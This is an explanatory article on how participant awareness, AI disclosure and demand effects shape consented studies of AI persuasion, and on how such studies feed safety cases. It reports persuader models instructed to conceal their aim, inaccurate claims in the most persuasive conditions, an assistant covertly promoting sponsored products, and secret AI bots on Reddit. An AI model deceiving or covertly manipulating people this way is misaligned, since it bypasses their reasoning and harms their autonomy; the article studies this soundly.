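# Participant awareness, AI disclosure and demand effects in consented studies of AI persuasion

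## What participants in a persuasion study know, and why it matters

AI persuasion research measures how far a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can change what people believe or do. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on volunteers who have given informed consent. They know that researchers are studying them, and they often know or guess that they are talking to an AI. A voter or a fraud victim who encountered the same model in ordinary life might know neither. Researchers disagree about whether this difference changes the results, and in which direction. This matters in practice because developers now publish such experiments alongside new models. Google DeepMind did so with Gemini 3 Pro in 2025, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) later described the methods in detail.

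### An ordinary study

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* reports three large experiments that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran on adults in the UK. Other researchers have since reused their procedure. Participants were recruited through Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for pay. Each participant wrote a few sentences about what they would change in the world, and a language model screened out anyone whose answer was incoherent. A consent form explained that the study might involve a conversation with an AI model.

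The participant then saw a political proposal, such as that the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. They rated it on three sliders from 0 to 100: whether they supported it, whether it was a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. The researchers reversed the "bad idea" score and averaged the three. They also asked the participant to explain the rating.

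Participants then had a typed conversation of two to ten turns with the model. The model had instructions to persuade them to support the proposal, or to strengthen their support if they already agreed, and not to reveal that goal. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards they rated the same proposal on the same three sliders, explained any change, and rated the conversation on qualities such as enjoyment and strength of argument.

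The study ended with a debriefing, where the researchers told participants outright for the first time that they had set out to measure whether language models could persuade people on political issues. They also confirmed that an AI had written the messages and reminded participants that they could withdraw their answers.

### Four things a participant may know

By the second rating, participants in that study had *study awareness*, meaning they knew they were taking part in research. They also had good reason to think their partner was an AI, since the consent form had raised the possibility. Nobody had told them that the AI was trying to persuade them, but they could work that out after reading nine minutes of one-sided argument for a policy. Nobody had told them what result the researchers expected either, but having to rate the same proposal before and after the argument was a fairly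 strong hint that the researchers were looking for a change.

Researchers can reveal any one of these things without revealing the others. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) matched consenting participants with either an AI or a human persuader. Some of the human persuaders were champion debaters. Participants knew they were in a study, but the researchers did not tell them whether their persuader was an AI or a human.

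*Identity disclosure* means telling someone that a message or a conversation partner is an AI. *Purpose disclosure* means telling them that the AI is trying to persuade them, and of what. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared identity disclosure alone with both kinds together. One group saw a card explaining that their partner was "an AI chatbot, not a person". Another saw the same card with an added warning that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion", followed by the position it would argue for and the main part of its instructions. Even from the fuller card, participants could not tell whether the researchers expected the warning to work. Conversely, a researcher could tell participants that people usually move towards the proposal, but not tell them who or what writes the messages.

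Some researchers go further and use a *cover story*, a false or incomplete account of a study's purpose which they correct in the debriefing. Akbulut and colleagues told some participants that they were testing a new AI investment platform. In a shopping experiment, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), the AI had instructions to promote sponsored products, and most shoppers did not notice. People may also not know that they are in a study at all. In the covert Reddit experiment that Ho described in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, members of a debating forum had invited others to change their minds, but did not know about the research or the AI.

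Those forum members were not *unaware targets* in the full sense of people who know neither that researchers are studying them nor that anyone is trying to influence them. A covert influence campaign would aim for both kinds of unawareness, but a consented study cannot produce both, because people who consent know they are being studied.

Participants' beliefs can also differ from what researchers disclose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave one group no label, yet 98 to 99 per cent of every group said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. The researchers had also presented the chat to everyone as outreach from "a campaign promoting this policy", so even the unlabelled group had a clue to the chat's purpose. Even without a label, people can acquire what psychologists call *persuasion knowledge*, which is the recognition that someone is trying to persuade them and an understanding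 of how.

### Measuring a shift

These studies usually measure an attitude shift, the change in a 0 to 100 rating. Researchers report it in two ways that are easy to confuse. A before-and-after shift is a participant's second rating minus their first, while a difference from a control group compares people who met the persuader with people who did not. In the UK experiments described above, most of the control group also chatted with an AI, but about dogs, cats, working from home or the merits of printed books. The most effective instructions were to concentrate on facts and evidence. When the model had these instructions, the group it tried to persuade ended up 10.6 points above the control group.

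That figure can count as the effect of the conversation because the researchers assigned people to groups at random. Random assignment spreads age, party loyalty and prior opinion evenly across large groups, so a gap at the end has to come from what happened in between. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, by contrast, had no group without persuasion. Their "control group" talked to the persuasive chatbot without a disclosure, and its shift of 12.6 points is a before-and-after change, which would include any drift from answering the same questions twice. Comparisons between their groups are still fair because the drift should be the same in each.

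Random assignment does not remove the effects of consent, however, because everyone in every group has consented. If knowing about the study makes people harder to persuade, subtracting the change in a control group that talked about dogs does not correct for this, and researchers cannot tell from the data how much persuasion was lost.

The same difficulty arises with *demand effects*, changes in participants' answers or behaviour that come from their beliefs about what the researchers expect. A demand effect that is equally strong in two groups cancels out when researchers compare them, but one that is stronger in one group does not. This is called *differential demand*. For example, a person who has just heard the case for net zero has a very good idea which answer on carbon emissions the researchers expect, while a person who has chatted about dogs has little idea.

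### Persuasion and manipulation

We also can't tell from a ten-point shift how the model produced it. Akbulut and colleagues treat persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour, and manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion. In rational persuasion, the persuader is open about the goal, offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if these survive the other person's scrutiny. A manipulator bypasses or weakens that scrutiny by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Deception, the deliberate creation of false beliefs, is one kind of manipulation. On this account, manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, because it attacks their ability to decide for themselves. It does further harm if it changes what they do in a way that is bad for them.

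A model's *manipulative capability* is how far it can change beliefs or behaviour by means that bypass or impair a person's reasoning. Sliders do not measure this directly, because they record the same shift whether a participant was moved by a true statistic or an invented one. In the UK experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated that 30 per cent of the checkable claims in the most persuasive conditions were inaccurate. In the later comparison with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were wrong. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because the changes they record may come from legitimate arguments as well as manipulative ones.

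### Inability arguments

Developers care about these measurements partly because of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a given setting. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sort the arguments used in them with an analogy. A diamond may be safe from a robber because the robber is in jail, has given up stealing, or is an infant who cannot yet walk. The last is an *inability argument*, which holds that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm, regardless of its intentions or the restrictions around it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely mainly on inability arguments, and located most of the work in justifying the threshold at which a capability becomes dangerous and showing that the tests of that capability are valid.

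Clymer and colleagues describe how such an argument works. Testers list the ways in which a model, or a person using it, could cause the harm. For each, they design a proxy task, a safe exercise chosen so that a model that fails it could not do the real thing. They then train the model on the task, in case it is hiding or failing to show an ability, and check that it still fails. For manipulation, the natural proxy task is to try to change the minds of consenting adults.

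Measuring whether AI persuasion works requires human participants. Akbulut and colleagues point out that a manipulation attempt succeeds only if a person changes their view, so testing the model's text alone can show how often the model attempts manipulation but not how often it succeeds. Having a second language model play the user does not solve this, because the result is only as good as the imitation. When the researchers generated artificial dialogues for comparison, the model used manipulative tactics more often than it had with real participants.

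Participants, however, bring their own state of mind to the test, which makes the inability argument vulnerable because it must hold in every realistic setting. A model that could mislead only unsuspecting people would still have the dangerous capability, since there are plenty of them. Training the model harder on the proxy task brings out more of what it can do, but doesn't change how wary or obliging the participants are.

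The two possible errors have very different consequences. Suppose a developer decides that a model needs extra safeguards if it can move opinions by 15 points, and a consented study finds 9. If unaware people would move by 18, the developer releases a dangerous model because it passed the test. If they would move by only 4, the study has exaggerated the risk, but the developer is still right that the model doesn't need the extra safeguards. Clymer and colleagues recommend a margin of safety, meaning evidence that a model falls well below the dangerous level, not just under it. The margin here is 6 points, and nobody can tell whether that is enough without a rough estimate of how much consent distorts the measurement.

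### Two rival claims

One view is that consented studies always underestimate the danger of AI persuasion, and by a large amount. A consent form acts as a warning. Someone who has signed one and then finds an AI arguing for a policy has good reason to suspect that the experiment is about their opinion, and can check figures and think of counterarguments in a way that an unaware person has no such reason to do. Running more consented studies does not help, because their errors all go in the same direction and will not average out. The underestimate should be largest for manipulation, since a technique that depends on bypassing a person's judgement will work badly on someone who is already on guard. Consented results would then be a lower bound, and a developer could learn very little from a low result about how large the effect could be. The University of Zurich researchers behind the covert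 Reddit experiment defended it on this ground, arguing, as Ho reported, that experiments with consent "can't simulate how users behave when unaware of persuasive attempts".

They also objected that earlier studies often relied on paid participants, which is the starting point for the opposite view. On this view, paid volunteers are *easier* to persuade than the public because they are attentive, cooperative and willing to sit through the whole argument. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr excluded 56 people who failed a writing test and another 53 who failed two attention checks, and required everyone else to complete at least two rounds of chat. They acknowledge that people approached by a real campaign could ignore it or leave sooner. In the comparison with human experts, the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues concede that such sustained engagement is hard to reproduce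 outside a paid survey, and that people who would never sign up for such a conversation may respond differently. Participants who want to be helpful may also report more change than they feel. If these effects outweigh any wariness among participants, consented studies overstate what a model can do, and an inability argument based on them is conservative.

The two claims partly concern different quantities, so they conflict less than they seem to. If a model moves unaware people by 15 points when they talk to it, and a consented study records only 10, the first claim is right about the effect of a conversation. But if only one person in fifty answers the model's opening message, the average shift among everyone it approached is 0.3 points, and the second claim is right about the effect on the public. An election campaign would care mostly about that average, while a fraudster who needs one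 accountant to approve one payment would care about the effect of a conversation.

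## How awareness could lower or raise the measured effect

Each claim assumes something about how people behave once they know they are in a study. Psychologists and economists had theories about this long before chatbots existed, mostly to explain how people respond to advertising and laboratory experiments. Some of them predict that participants will resist persuasion, and others that they will go along with it.

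### Why participants might hold back

The idea of persuasion knowledge comes from consumer research. Friestad and Wright (1994) proposed in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* that people learn what marketers want and which tactics they use, and draw on this knowledge to cope with sales attempts and to judge the marketer. A shopper who hears that an offer ends tonight may hurry, but one who recognises the deadline as a sales tactic will probably give it less weight and think less of the shop. A consent form could likewise lead participants to treat a chatbot's facts as a sales pitch.

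Recognising persuasion does not always lead people to resist it, though. Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues pooled 61 papers on labels for sponsored content and found that the labels increased resistance and made the source less credible. But *Beyond Skepticism*, by Isaac and Grayson (2017), showed that people who are thinking about persuasion can trust a seller *more* if the seller's tactic is credible. A later review, *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), found that most studies point towards less favourable judgements but that the results vary considerably. The most persuasive chatbots argue from facts and evidence, which is among the most credible tactics, so recognising it may weaken persuasion less than recognising a fake deadline would.

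People can also discount only the tactics they notice. Williams, Fitzsimons and Block contrast open persuasion, which people tend to filter through their persuasion knowledge, with influence that changes behaviour without their awareness. This weakens the argument that consented studies must underestimate manipulation more than other kinds of persuasion. A wary participant can discount a chatbot's enthusiasm for net zero, but may not be able to tell an invented statistic from a real one. Unless they check it, they may be no better protected than someone who suspects nothing.

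Another kind of resistance comes from wanting to make up one's own mind. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that people feel free to choose their own opinions, and that pressure to adopt a particular one produces *reactance*, a motivation to restore that freedom. Sensenig and Brehm (1968), in *Attitude Change from an Implied Threat to Attitudinal Freedom*, tested this on students who expected to write five short essays. Each student received a note, supposedly from another student, naming the side they would both take on the first issue, which was always the side the recipient already favoured. Students whose note made a polite request moved 1.4 points further towards that side on a 31-point scale, while those who got an order, and expected four more orders, moved 4.2 points away from it.

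Sensenig and Brehm did not expect reversals like this to be common. Useful information and an apparently expert source both counteract reactance, so reactance usually weakens persuasion without reversing it. A polite chatbot that offers plenty of facts is therefore unlikely to provoke reactance. Consent may reduce it further, since participants chose to take part and can leave. Telling participants the study's purpose is more likely to provoke it, because people oppose a position more when they see a strong intent to persuade them of it (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026, *Don't Tread on Me*).

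Reactance and persuasion knowledge would both shrink a measured shift, but they should feel different to the participant. Researchers usually measure reactance as a mix of anger and negative thoughts. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told participants that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, participants argued back more in their heads, but their anger stayed near the bottom of the scale, which looks more like persuasion knowledge. The researchers asked about anger and counterarguing only after the second attitude rating, so they could not show that either caused the smaller shift.

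Some participants may distrust AI itself and show *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to use an algorithm's advice less than its accuracy deserves. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) reports that 90 per cent of judges in one American bail court did worse than an algorithm when they overruled it. Either distrust or overconfidence could explain this. Reading about AI in the consent form gives participants a reason to discount messages as machine-made, which they would not have if they took the AI for a human being.

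Participants may also want to look independent. Almog paid 220 people to identify blurred images with an AI's help, and everyone had a short video call afterwards to find out whether they had won a bonus. Half knew that the researcher would also use the call to review how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Their switching rate was 4.5 percentage points lower, and they got fewer images right, although the bonus depended only on accuracy. A persuasion study also records how far each participant gave way to an AI. Most participants in these studies never meet the researcher, so the pressure is probably weaker, but someone whose view has moved by 15 points may still report a change of only 10.

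### Why participants might go along

The classic argument for the opposite error comes from the psychiatrist Martin Orne's *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (1962). Orne asked acquaintances to do five push-ups as a favour, and they tended to ask why, whereas others who had agreed to take part in an experiment asked where to do them. In another trial, people added up rows of random digits, tore each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces, and started on the next. They continued for hours and later said they had taken it for a test of endurance or something similar. These were informal trials with three or four people in each group, but they illustrate how much people will do once they have agreed to be in an experiment.

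Orne argued that volunteers want the study to succeed. They look for clues to its purpose (Orne called these clues *demand characteristics*) and try to behave in a way that supports the hypothesis, often without realising it. The procedure itself is one such clue. Orne remarked that even the dullest student expects a change when a researcher gives the same test twice with something in between. Persuasion studies use this procedure.

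Orne suspected that clues to a study's purpose influence participants most when they convey it effectively but not obviously. Participants want to be honest as well as cooperative, and when the researcher's expectations become obvious, some overcorrect and answer in the opposite direction. It isn't clear whether the purpose of a persuasion study is that obvious to participants, some of whom may deliberately avoid changing their answers.

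*Experimenter demand effects in economic experiments* (Zizzo, 2009) separates *social* demand effects, which come from pressure that participants feel from the researcher, from *purely cognitive* ones, which come from working out what an unfamiliar task requires. A purely cognitive effect could occur if a participant sees the carbon sliders for the second time and takes the question to mean "how good was the case you have just heard?" They may answer 70 while their own support for the policy is still 60. A promise of anonymity would not help, because they are not trying to please anyone, but a clearer question might.

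Zizzo also argues that demand effects are usually a problem only when they push in the direction that the researchers predict. This makes sense for researchers trying to show that an effect exists, since demand in the opposite direction only makes the effect harder to show. In an inability argument, however, a developer wants to show that a model cannot persuade people, and should worry most about participants who deliberately resist persuasion, because they could hide a real effect.

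Other features of a consented study could make the AI more persuasive, rather than making people report a change they don't feel. One is trust in whoever is running the study. Orne observed that people accept almost any request from a reputable investigator because they assume it has a legitimate purpose. Participants may likewise assume that a university would not let a chatbot give them false statistics, and so check the figures less than if a stranger had sent them. If so, consent makes people less wary of deception in particular.

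The attention that paid participants give could also raise the measured effect, since a person at home may read half a message with the television on. The AI label can raise it too. Someone who would suspect a party activist of spin may assume that a machine has no stake in the outcome, or that it knows more than a person would. Telling people that the source is an AI could therefore make them either more or less trusting, depending on what they already think of AI.

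### What a control group removes

De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, give a mathematical account of how demand enters a result. They imagine a participant choosing an answer *a*, such as a position on a slider, to maximise

U(a) = v(a) + a × φ × E[h]

Here v(a) is how much the participant likes the answer for its own sake, and φ is how much they care about pleasing the researcher. E[h] is their belief about what the researcher wants. It runs from −1, if they are sure the researcher wants a low answer, to +1, if they are sure the researcher wants a high one, and is 0 if they have no idea. Demand has no effect if φ or E[h] is zero, as de Quidt and colleagues expect for people who do not know that an experiment is taking place. If φ is negative, the participant is a "defier" who does the opposite of what the researcher seems to want.

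The distortion also depends on v(a). Participants who would lose a lot by giving a slightly different answer will not change it much to please anyone. Moving a slider on carbon policy from 60 to 63 has no consequences for the participant, and few people could say which number reflects their true attitude, so attitude ratings should be fairly easy to distort in this way.

Comparing two groups then gives

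observed difference = true effect + demand in the persuaded group − demand in the control group

Suppose that a tendency to agree with any policy the researchers present adds 1 point in both groups, and that hearing the case for net zero adds another 2 in the treatment group by suggesting which answer the researchers want. The 1 point cancels out, but the 2 points stay in the result, because a control conversation about dogs doesn't make people more likely to think the researchers want support for carbon policy, however eager they are to help. A control conversation that discussed carbon policy without taking a side would be a closer match, but it still wouldn't suggest which answer the researchers want.

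Random assignment does not prevent this, because the treatment itself creates the difference in beliefs. De Quidt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which a person divides 10 dollars with a stranger. Someone who would naturally give 4 dollars whether or not the stranger knew about the game might give 5 in the version where the stranger knows, because generosity seems expected, and nothing in the other version, because selfishness seems expected. The experiment would then show a 5-dollar effect when the true effect is zero.

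Control participants may also work out that they are the control group. Orne described a sensory deprivation experiment in which nobody was cut off from sights or sounds. Everyone sat for four hours in a well-lit room with food and water. Some had signed alarming release forms and had a red panic button, while the others had no button and knew they were controls. The groups differed in the direction Orne predicted on 13 of 14 measures, although only six of the differences passed even a lenient statistical test. In a persuasion study, a person who has chatted about dogs and then has to rate carbon policy again might guess that they aren't supposed to change their answer. If they repeat their first answer for that reason, the gap between the groups widens.

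Demand effects can bias results in either direction. A World Bank blog post on demand effects describes a business competition in which firms that had received support overstated how many people they employed, which would exaggerate the benefit. In a trial of cash payments to families, people overstated school attendance, but the control group did so more, which would hide some of the benefit.

Tests of AI labels cannot measure the effect of study awareness, since all participants know about the study. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) makes the same point about an experiment in which some writers were warned that software would scan their work for AI text. Comparing them with the unwarned writers could only show the added effect of the warning.

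### A simple model

These influences fit into one rough formula:

measured effect = (effect on an unaware target) × (1 − share lost to resistance) + differential demand

The effect on an unaware target is the average shift among people who suspect nothing, take part in the conversation and give it their usual attention. The share lost is a net figure, because persuasion knowledge, reactance and distrust increase it, while trust in the university and careful reading reduce it and could make it negative. Differential demand is only the extra change that people report because of what they think the researchers expect.

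Suppose an AI would move unaware people by 10 points, but participants' wariness removes 40 per cent of this and differential demand adds 2 points. The measured effect is then 10 × 0.6 + 2 = 8 points, so the study underestimates the AI's effect by a fifth. If wariness removes only 10 per cent and differential demand adds 3 points, the measured effect is 10 × 0.9 + 3 = 12 points, and the study overestimates the AI's effect by a fifth.

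| Effect on unaware people | Share lost | Differential demand | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | +2 | 8 |
| 10 | 10% | +3 | 12 |
| 10 | 40% | −2 | 4 |
| 2 | 40% | +2 | 3.2 |
| 16 | 50% | 0 | 8 |
| 5 | 0% | +3 | 8 |

A study overestimates the effect when differential demand adds more points than resistance removes. If resistance removes 40 per cent of the true effect and demand adds 2 points, the two cancel out at a true effect of 5 points. The study would overestimate effects smaller than that and underestimate larger ones. This is awkward for safety testing because the more persuasive models, whose effects would be underestimated, are also the more dangerous ones.

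A small measured effect could consist entirely of demand effects. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) used demand cues to push two groups in opposite directions. The cues could not make real effects disappear, but in large online samples they could produce an effect where there was none.

Three rows in the table have a measured effect of 8 points, with true effects of 5, 10 and 16. A single consented study gives researchers one number for three unknowns, so they need separate evidence about resistance and demand before they can draw conclusions about unaware people. The demand term may be small. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) concludes that its potential impact is limited. If that is right, the share lost to resistance matters most.

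The formula treats the share lost as the same for everybody, although Isaac and Grayson's work suggests it depends on the tactic. It also treats demand as a fixed number of points, but a more convincing argument might give participants a clearer idea of the answer the researchers want. And if reactance turned people against a proposal, as it did with Sensenig and Brehm's students, the share lost would be more than 100 per cent.

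### One person or a whole population

The formula applies to people who talk to the AI, not to everyone a campaign approaches. In the first example, if only one person in fifty replies to the AI and the rest do not change, the average effect on everyone approached is 0.2 points. The study's estimate of 8 points is then a fifth lower than the effect on people who engage, but forty times the average effect on everyone approached. The study would underestimate both effects only if more than 80 per cent of the people approached engaged.

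This calculation assumes that the people who reply are as persuadable as everyone else, which may not be true. Suppose a campaign messages 100,000 people, of whom 20,000 would move by 30 points if they talked to the AI and 80,000 would move by 5. If all of them talked to it, the average shift would be 10 points. But if one in ten of the more persuadable people replies, and only one in a hundred of the others, the 2,800 who engage move by 23 points on average, and the average shift across all 100,000 is 0.64 points. A paid study with a perfect cross-section of these people, and the same resistance and demand effects as before, would still report 8 points, understating the effect on those who engage by almost a factor of three.

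If the stubborn people are instead the ones who like to argue, the two reply rates swap. Then 8,200 people engage and move by 5.6 points on average, so the study's estimate of 8 points is too high for them as well as for the population.

Awareness can also change who engages. A warning might reduce persuasion mainly by deterring people from starting a conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could not detect this because their study required two rounds of chat. Low reply rates are a problem for campaigns that message strangers, but people who use a chatbot every day have already chosen to talk to it. If that chatbot began to steer their opinions, nearly all of them would be engaged, so the effect on the population would be close to the effect on each person.

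## AI labels on written messages

The simplest way to test whether an AI label makes people more or less trusting is to give everyone the same text and vary only what they learn about its author. This separates the effect of identity disclosure from the effects of everything else participants know. The answer also matters to legislators, since the European Union's AI Act requires labels on some AI-generated content.

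### One message, three labels

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) report a 2024 experiment with 1,601 Americans that tested whether AI labels make messages less persuasive. Each participant read a message about one of four policy questions: geoengineering, drug imports, salaries for college athletes, or the liability of social media platforms for harmful posts. The researchers chose topics on which few people have firm views, because a label can reduce a message's effect only if the message persuades some people to begin with.

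OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the messages, and the researchers corrected the factual errors by hand. Each message was about 100 words long, cited outside sources and quoted a named person, and all but the one on geoengineering gave statistics. The case for paying athletes, for example, gave college sports revenue and quoted a former Duke basketball player. One group read that the information came from an "expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", another that it came from a human policy expert, and the third read nothing about the author. Participants first picked a number from 1 to 10, supposedly to choose which model or expert they would hear from, but everyone with the same topic got the same text.

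Support for the policies moved by 9.74 points on average. The preprint of the same title (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports changes of 9.44 points with the AI label, 10.73 with the human label and 9.35 with no label. The researchers assigned the labels at random but had no control group that read nothing, so these are before-and-after changes.

| Outcome, on a scale of 0 to 100 | AI label compared with no label | AI label compared with human label |
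|---|---|---|
| Support for the policy | +0.11 (−1.73 to 1.96) | −1.04 (−2.89 to 0.80) |
| Confidence in one's own answer | +0.38 (−1.41 to 2.17) | −0.80 (−2.59 to 0.99) |
| Perceived accuracy of the message | −0.35 (−2.67 to 1.96) | −1.19 (−3.50 to 1.13) |
| Willingness to share it | −1.65 (−5.49 to 2.19) | −1.66 (−5.49 to 2.18) |

The brackets contain 95 per cent confidence intervals, roughly the ranges of true differences that fit the data. Every interval includes zero, so none of the differences is statistically significant.

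Labels can't work on people who don't believe them, but 94.6 per cent of the AI-label group and 89.3 per cent of the human-label group passed a check of whether they believed theirs. The check was generous, because it passed anyone who named the kind of author given on the label and also anyone who had not questioned the authorship until they were asked about it in the survey. When Gallegos and colleagues left out those who failed, the gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance, while the gap between the AI label and no label stayed at almost zero. The larger gap is hard to interpret because leaving people out after random assignment can make the groups differ, and here it removed 57 people from the human-label group but only 29 from the AI-label group. Those 57 may have been the readers best at recognising AI text.

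### How large an effect they could have missed

Gallegos and colleagues chose their sample size to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 3-point difference between the AI and human labels. The standard error in the preprint implies that they would have missed a true difference of 2 points about 40 per cent of the time, and a true difference of 1 point about 80 per cent of the time.

An equivalence test can show that an effect is smaller than a stated size, which is more informative than failing to detect an effect. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that such a test would have ruled out a difference of 2 points in either direction between the AI label and no label. Between the AI label and the human expert label, it could have ruled out a difference of 3 points but not 2.

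Compared with no label, the AI label might have reduced a message's persuasive effect by up to 18 per cent, although the best estimate is no reduction. Compared with the human label, it might have reduced the effect by up to 27 per cent, with a best estimate of 10 per cent.

The relevant comparison depends on what an unaware person would assume about the author. Among participants who saw no label, 39 per cent thought a human had written the message, 31 per cent thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. Because many of them already suspected an AI, comparing them with participants who saw the AI label understates the effect of believing that an AI wrote the text. Participants who saw the AI label and those who saw the human label differed far more in what they believed, but the human label also described the author as qualified in policy. If a covert campaign posed as an ordinary voter,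 disclosing that an AI wrote its messages would not remove that kind of authority.

An average near zero could also hide opposite reactions. Compared with no label, the AI label raised the shift among Republicans by 4.7 points and lowered it among Democrats by 1.2, but neither result was significant after a correction for the number of groups tested. Participants above the median age moved 3.1 points less with the AI label than with the human one, and this difference remained significant after the correction. But their shift was only 1.4 points smaller than with no label, which could easily be chance.

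### Labels that did change something

Earlier research had suggested that labels would have a larger effect. Altay and Gilardi (2024) found in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* that readers doubted labelled headlines even when the headlines were true or written by a human. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people and organisations were trusted less when they disclosed using AI.

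This dislike of AI has weakened over time. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from two decades of experiments, most of them about algorithms and automated advice, not persuasive text. In studies from before 2010, people rated an AI's competence and performance about half a standard deviation lower than a human's. In studies from 2020 onwards, that gap had disappeared, although people still liked the AI slightly less and were slightly less willing to use it. In the same analysis, people rated AI lower than human experts but not lower than ordinary people. That fits Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, where the human expert did slightly better than both the AI and the anonymous author.

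Some later studies of written work found no penalty. In *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), 254 people read very short stories, and labels had no reliable effect on how much they enjoyed the stories or how original they found them. Other studies did find a penalty. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025), 3,861 British adults saw an article on universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with the line "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence". Compared with the unlabelled group, they rated the article 0.163 points less accurate on a five-point scale (about 4 points out of 100) and were slightly less interested in learning more about the policy, but their support for it was almost the same.

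The 4-point fall conflicts with Gallegos and colleagues' result for accuracy because it lies outside their interval. The wording of the labels may explain some of the difference, because "expert AI model" is more flattering than "ChatGPT". Familiarity with AI may explain more. Over half of the American participants used chatbots at least once a month, whereas in the British study 53 per cent of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI, or weren't sure. Wang and colleagues also gave some people a short explanation of generative AI before the article, which removed much of the fall in accuracy. A consent form that mentions AI might have a similar effect by making a later label less surprising.

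*The Disclosure Dilemma*, by Long, Oyewole and colleagues, tested labels on health messages. It showed 1,500 American adults four real social media posts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, some with a false notice that AI had generated or edited them. The notice lowered the posts' credibility by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, and people who saw it answered fewer questions about the content correctly. Long and colleagues describe this as 17 per cent less information retained, but 17 per cent is the fall in the *odds* of a right answer. Participants got 79 per cent of the questions right on average, so the fall is about 3 percentage points, or one extra wrong answer for every four people.

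Even a small loss of learning could matter for persuasion by chatbots that rely on facts, because people can't be persuaded by a statistic they didn't take in. The presence of a label doesn't seem to have distracted people, since a similar-looking label that denied any use of AI did not reduce learning. But Long and colleagues did not measure whether attitudes changed, and the labels made no difference to how often people clicked for more information.

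In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang asked 433 people in China to rate the credibility of eight posts about food and health, four true and four false. Some posts carried a red warning that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". The warning lowered ratings of true posts by about 0.2 points out of five, but raised ratings of false ones. Lin and Zhang suggest that readers regard machines as objective, which helps claims that merely sound factual, but trust a good explanation less when it lacks the human expertise they expect.

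If this held for persuasion in general, AI labels could increase the influence of a chatbot that invents evidence. But the label may simply have made readers less sure of their own judgement. Lin and Zhang had chosen true posts that people found fairly believable and false ones that people found fairly unbelievable, so uncertainty would move both ratings towards the middle of the scale, lowering those for true posts and raising those for false ones. The researchers had also told participants that some of the posts were incorrect, which few people hear before they read a social media feed. And they asked only how reliable each post was, not whether readers had changed their minds about food or health.

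### Why attitudes can hold when ratings fall

Only two of these studies, by Gallegos and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, measured support for a policy, and neither detected an effect of the AI label on it. The others measured what people remembered or what they thought of the text or its source. A reader can think less of an author and still accept the argument. Someone who learns that an AI wrote the case for paying athletes may rate it as less accurate, but the label does not discredit the college sports association's revenue figure or the quotation from the basketball player.

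Ratings of a message are also an unreliable measure of its effects. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, warn that asking people how effective a message seems may overestimate how much it persuades, partly because people give the answer that looks best. Placing a question about credibility just below an AI warning gives participants a strong hint about what the researchers expect, especially when participants have also seen posts without the warning, as Lin and Zhang's had. Zehnle and colleagues found that aversion to AI was twice as large when the same people judged both the AI and the human. That could be a demand effect, or comparing the two could make the difference more noticeable.

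Attitudes may also fall along with ratings, but by too little to detect. Participants in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment rated the messages' accuracy at about 64 out of 100. If persuasion is proportional to perceived accuracy, a label that lowered accuracy ratings by 4 points, as in the British study, would reduce the shift by about 6 per cent, or 0.6 points, which is far less than Gallegos and colleagues could detect. Wang and colleagues estimated that policy support fell by about 0.6 points out of 100, but their data are also consistent with anything from a fall of 2.7 points to a rise of 1.6. They did not measure support before participants read the article and had no group that did not read it, so it isn't clear that the article persuaded anyone.

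An AI label should matter more when the strength of the evidence depends on its source. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI-generated images. In their first experiment, an "AI-generated" label reduced belief in the posts' claims by 0.14 standard deviations. A photograph is evidence that an event happened only if someone was there to take it, so labeling the image as AI-generated removes that evidence. By contrast, a revenue figure in a written message is equally true or false whether a person or an AI wrote it.

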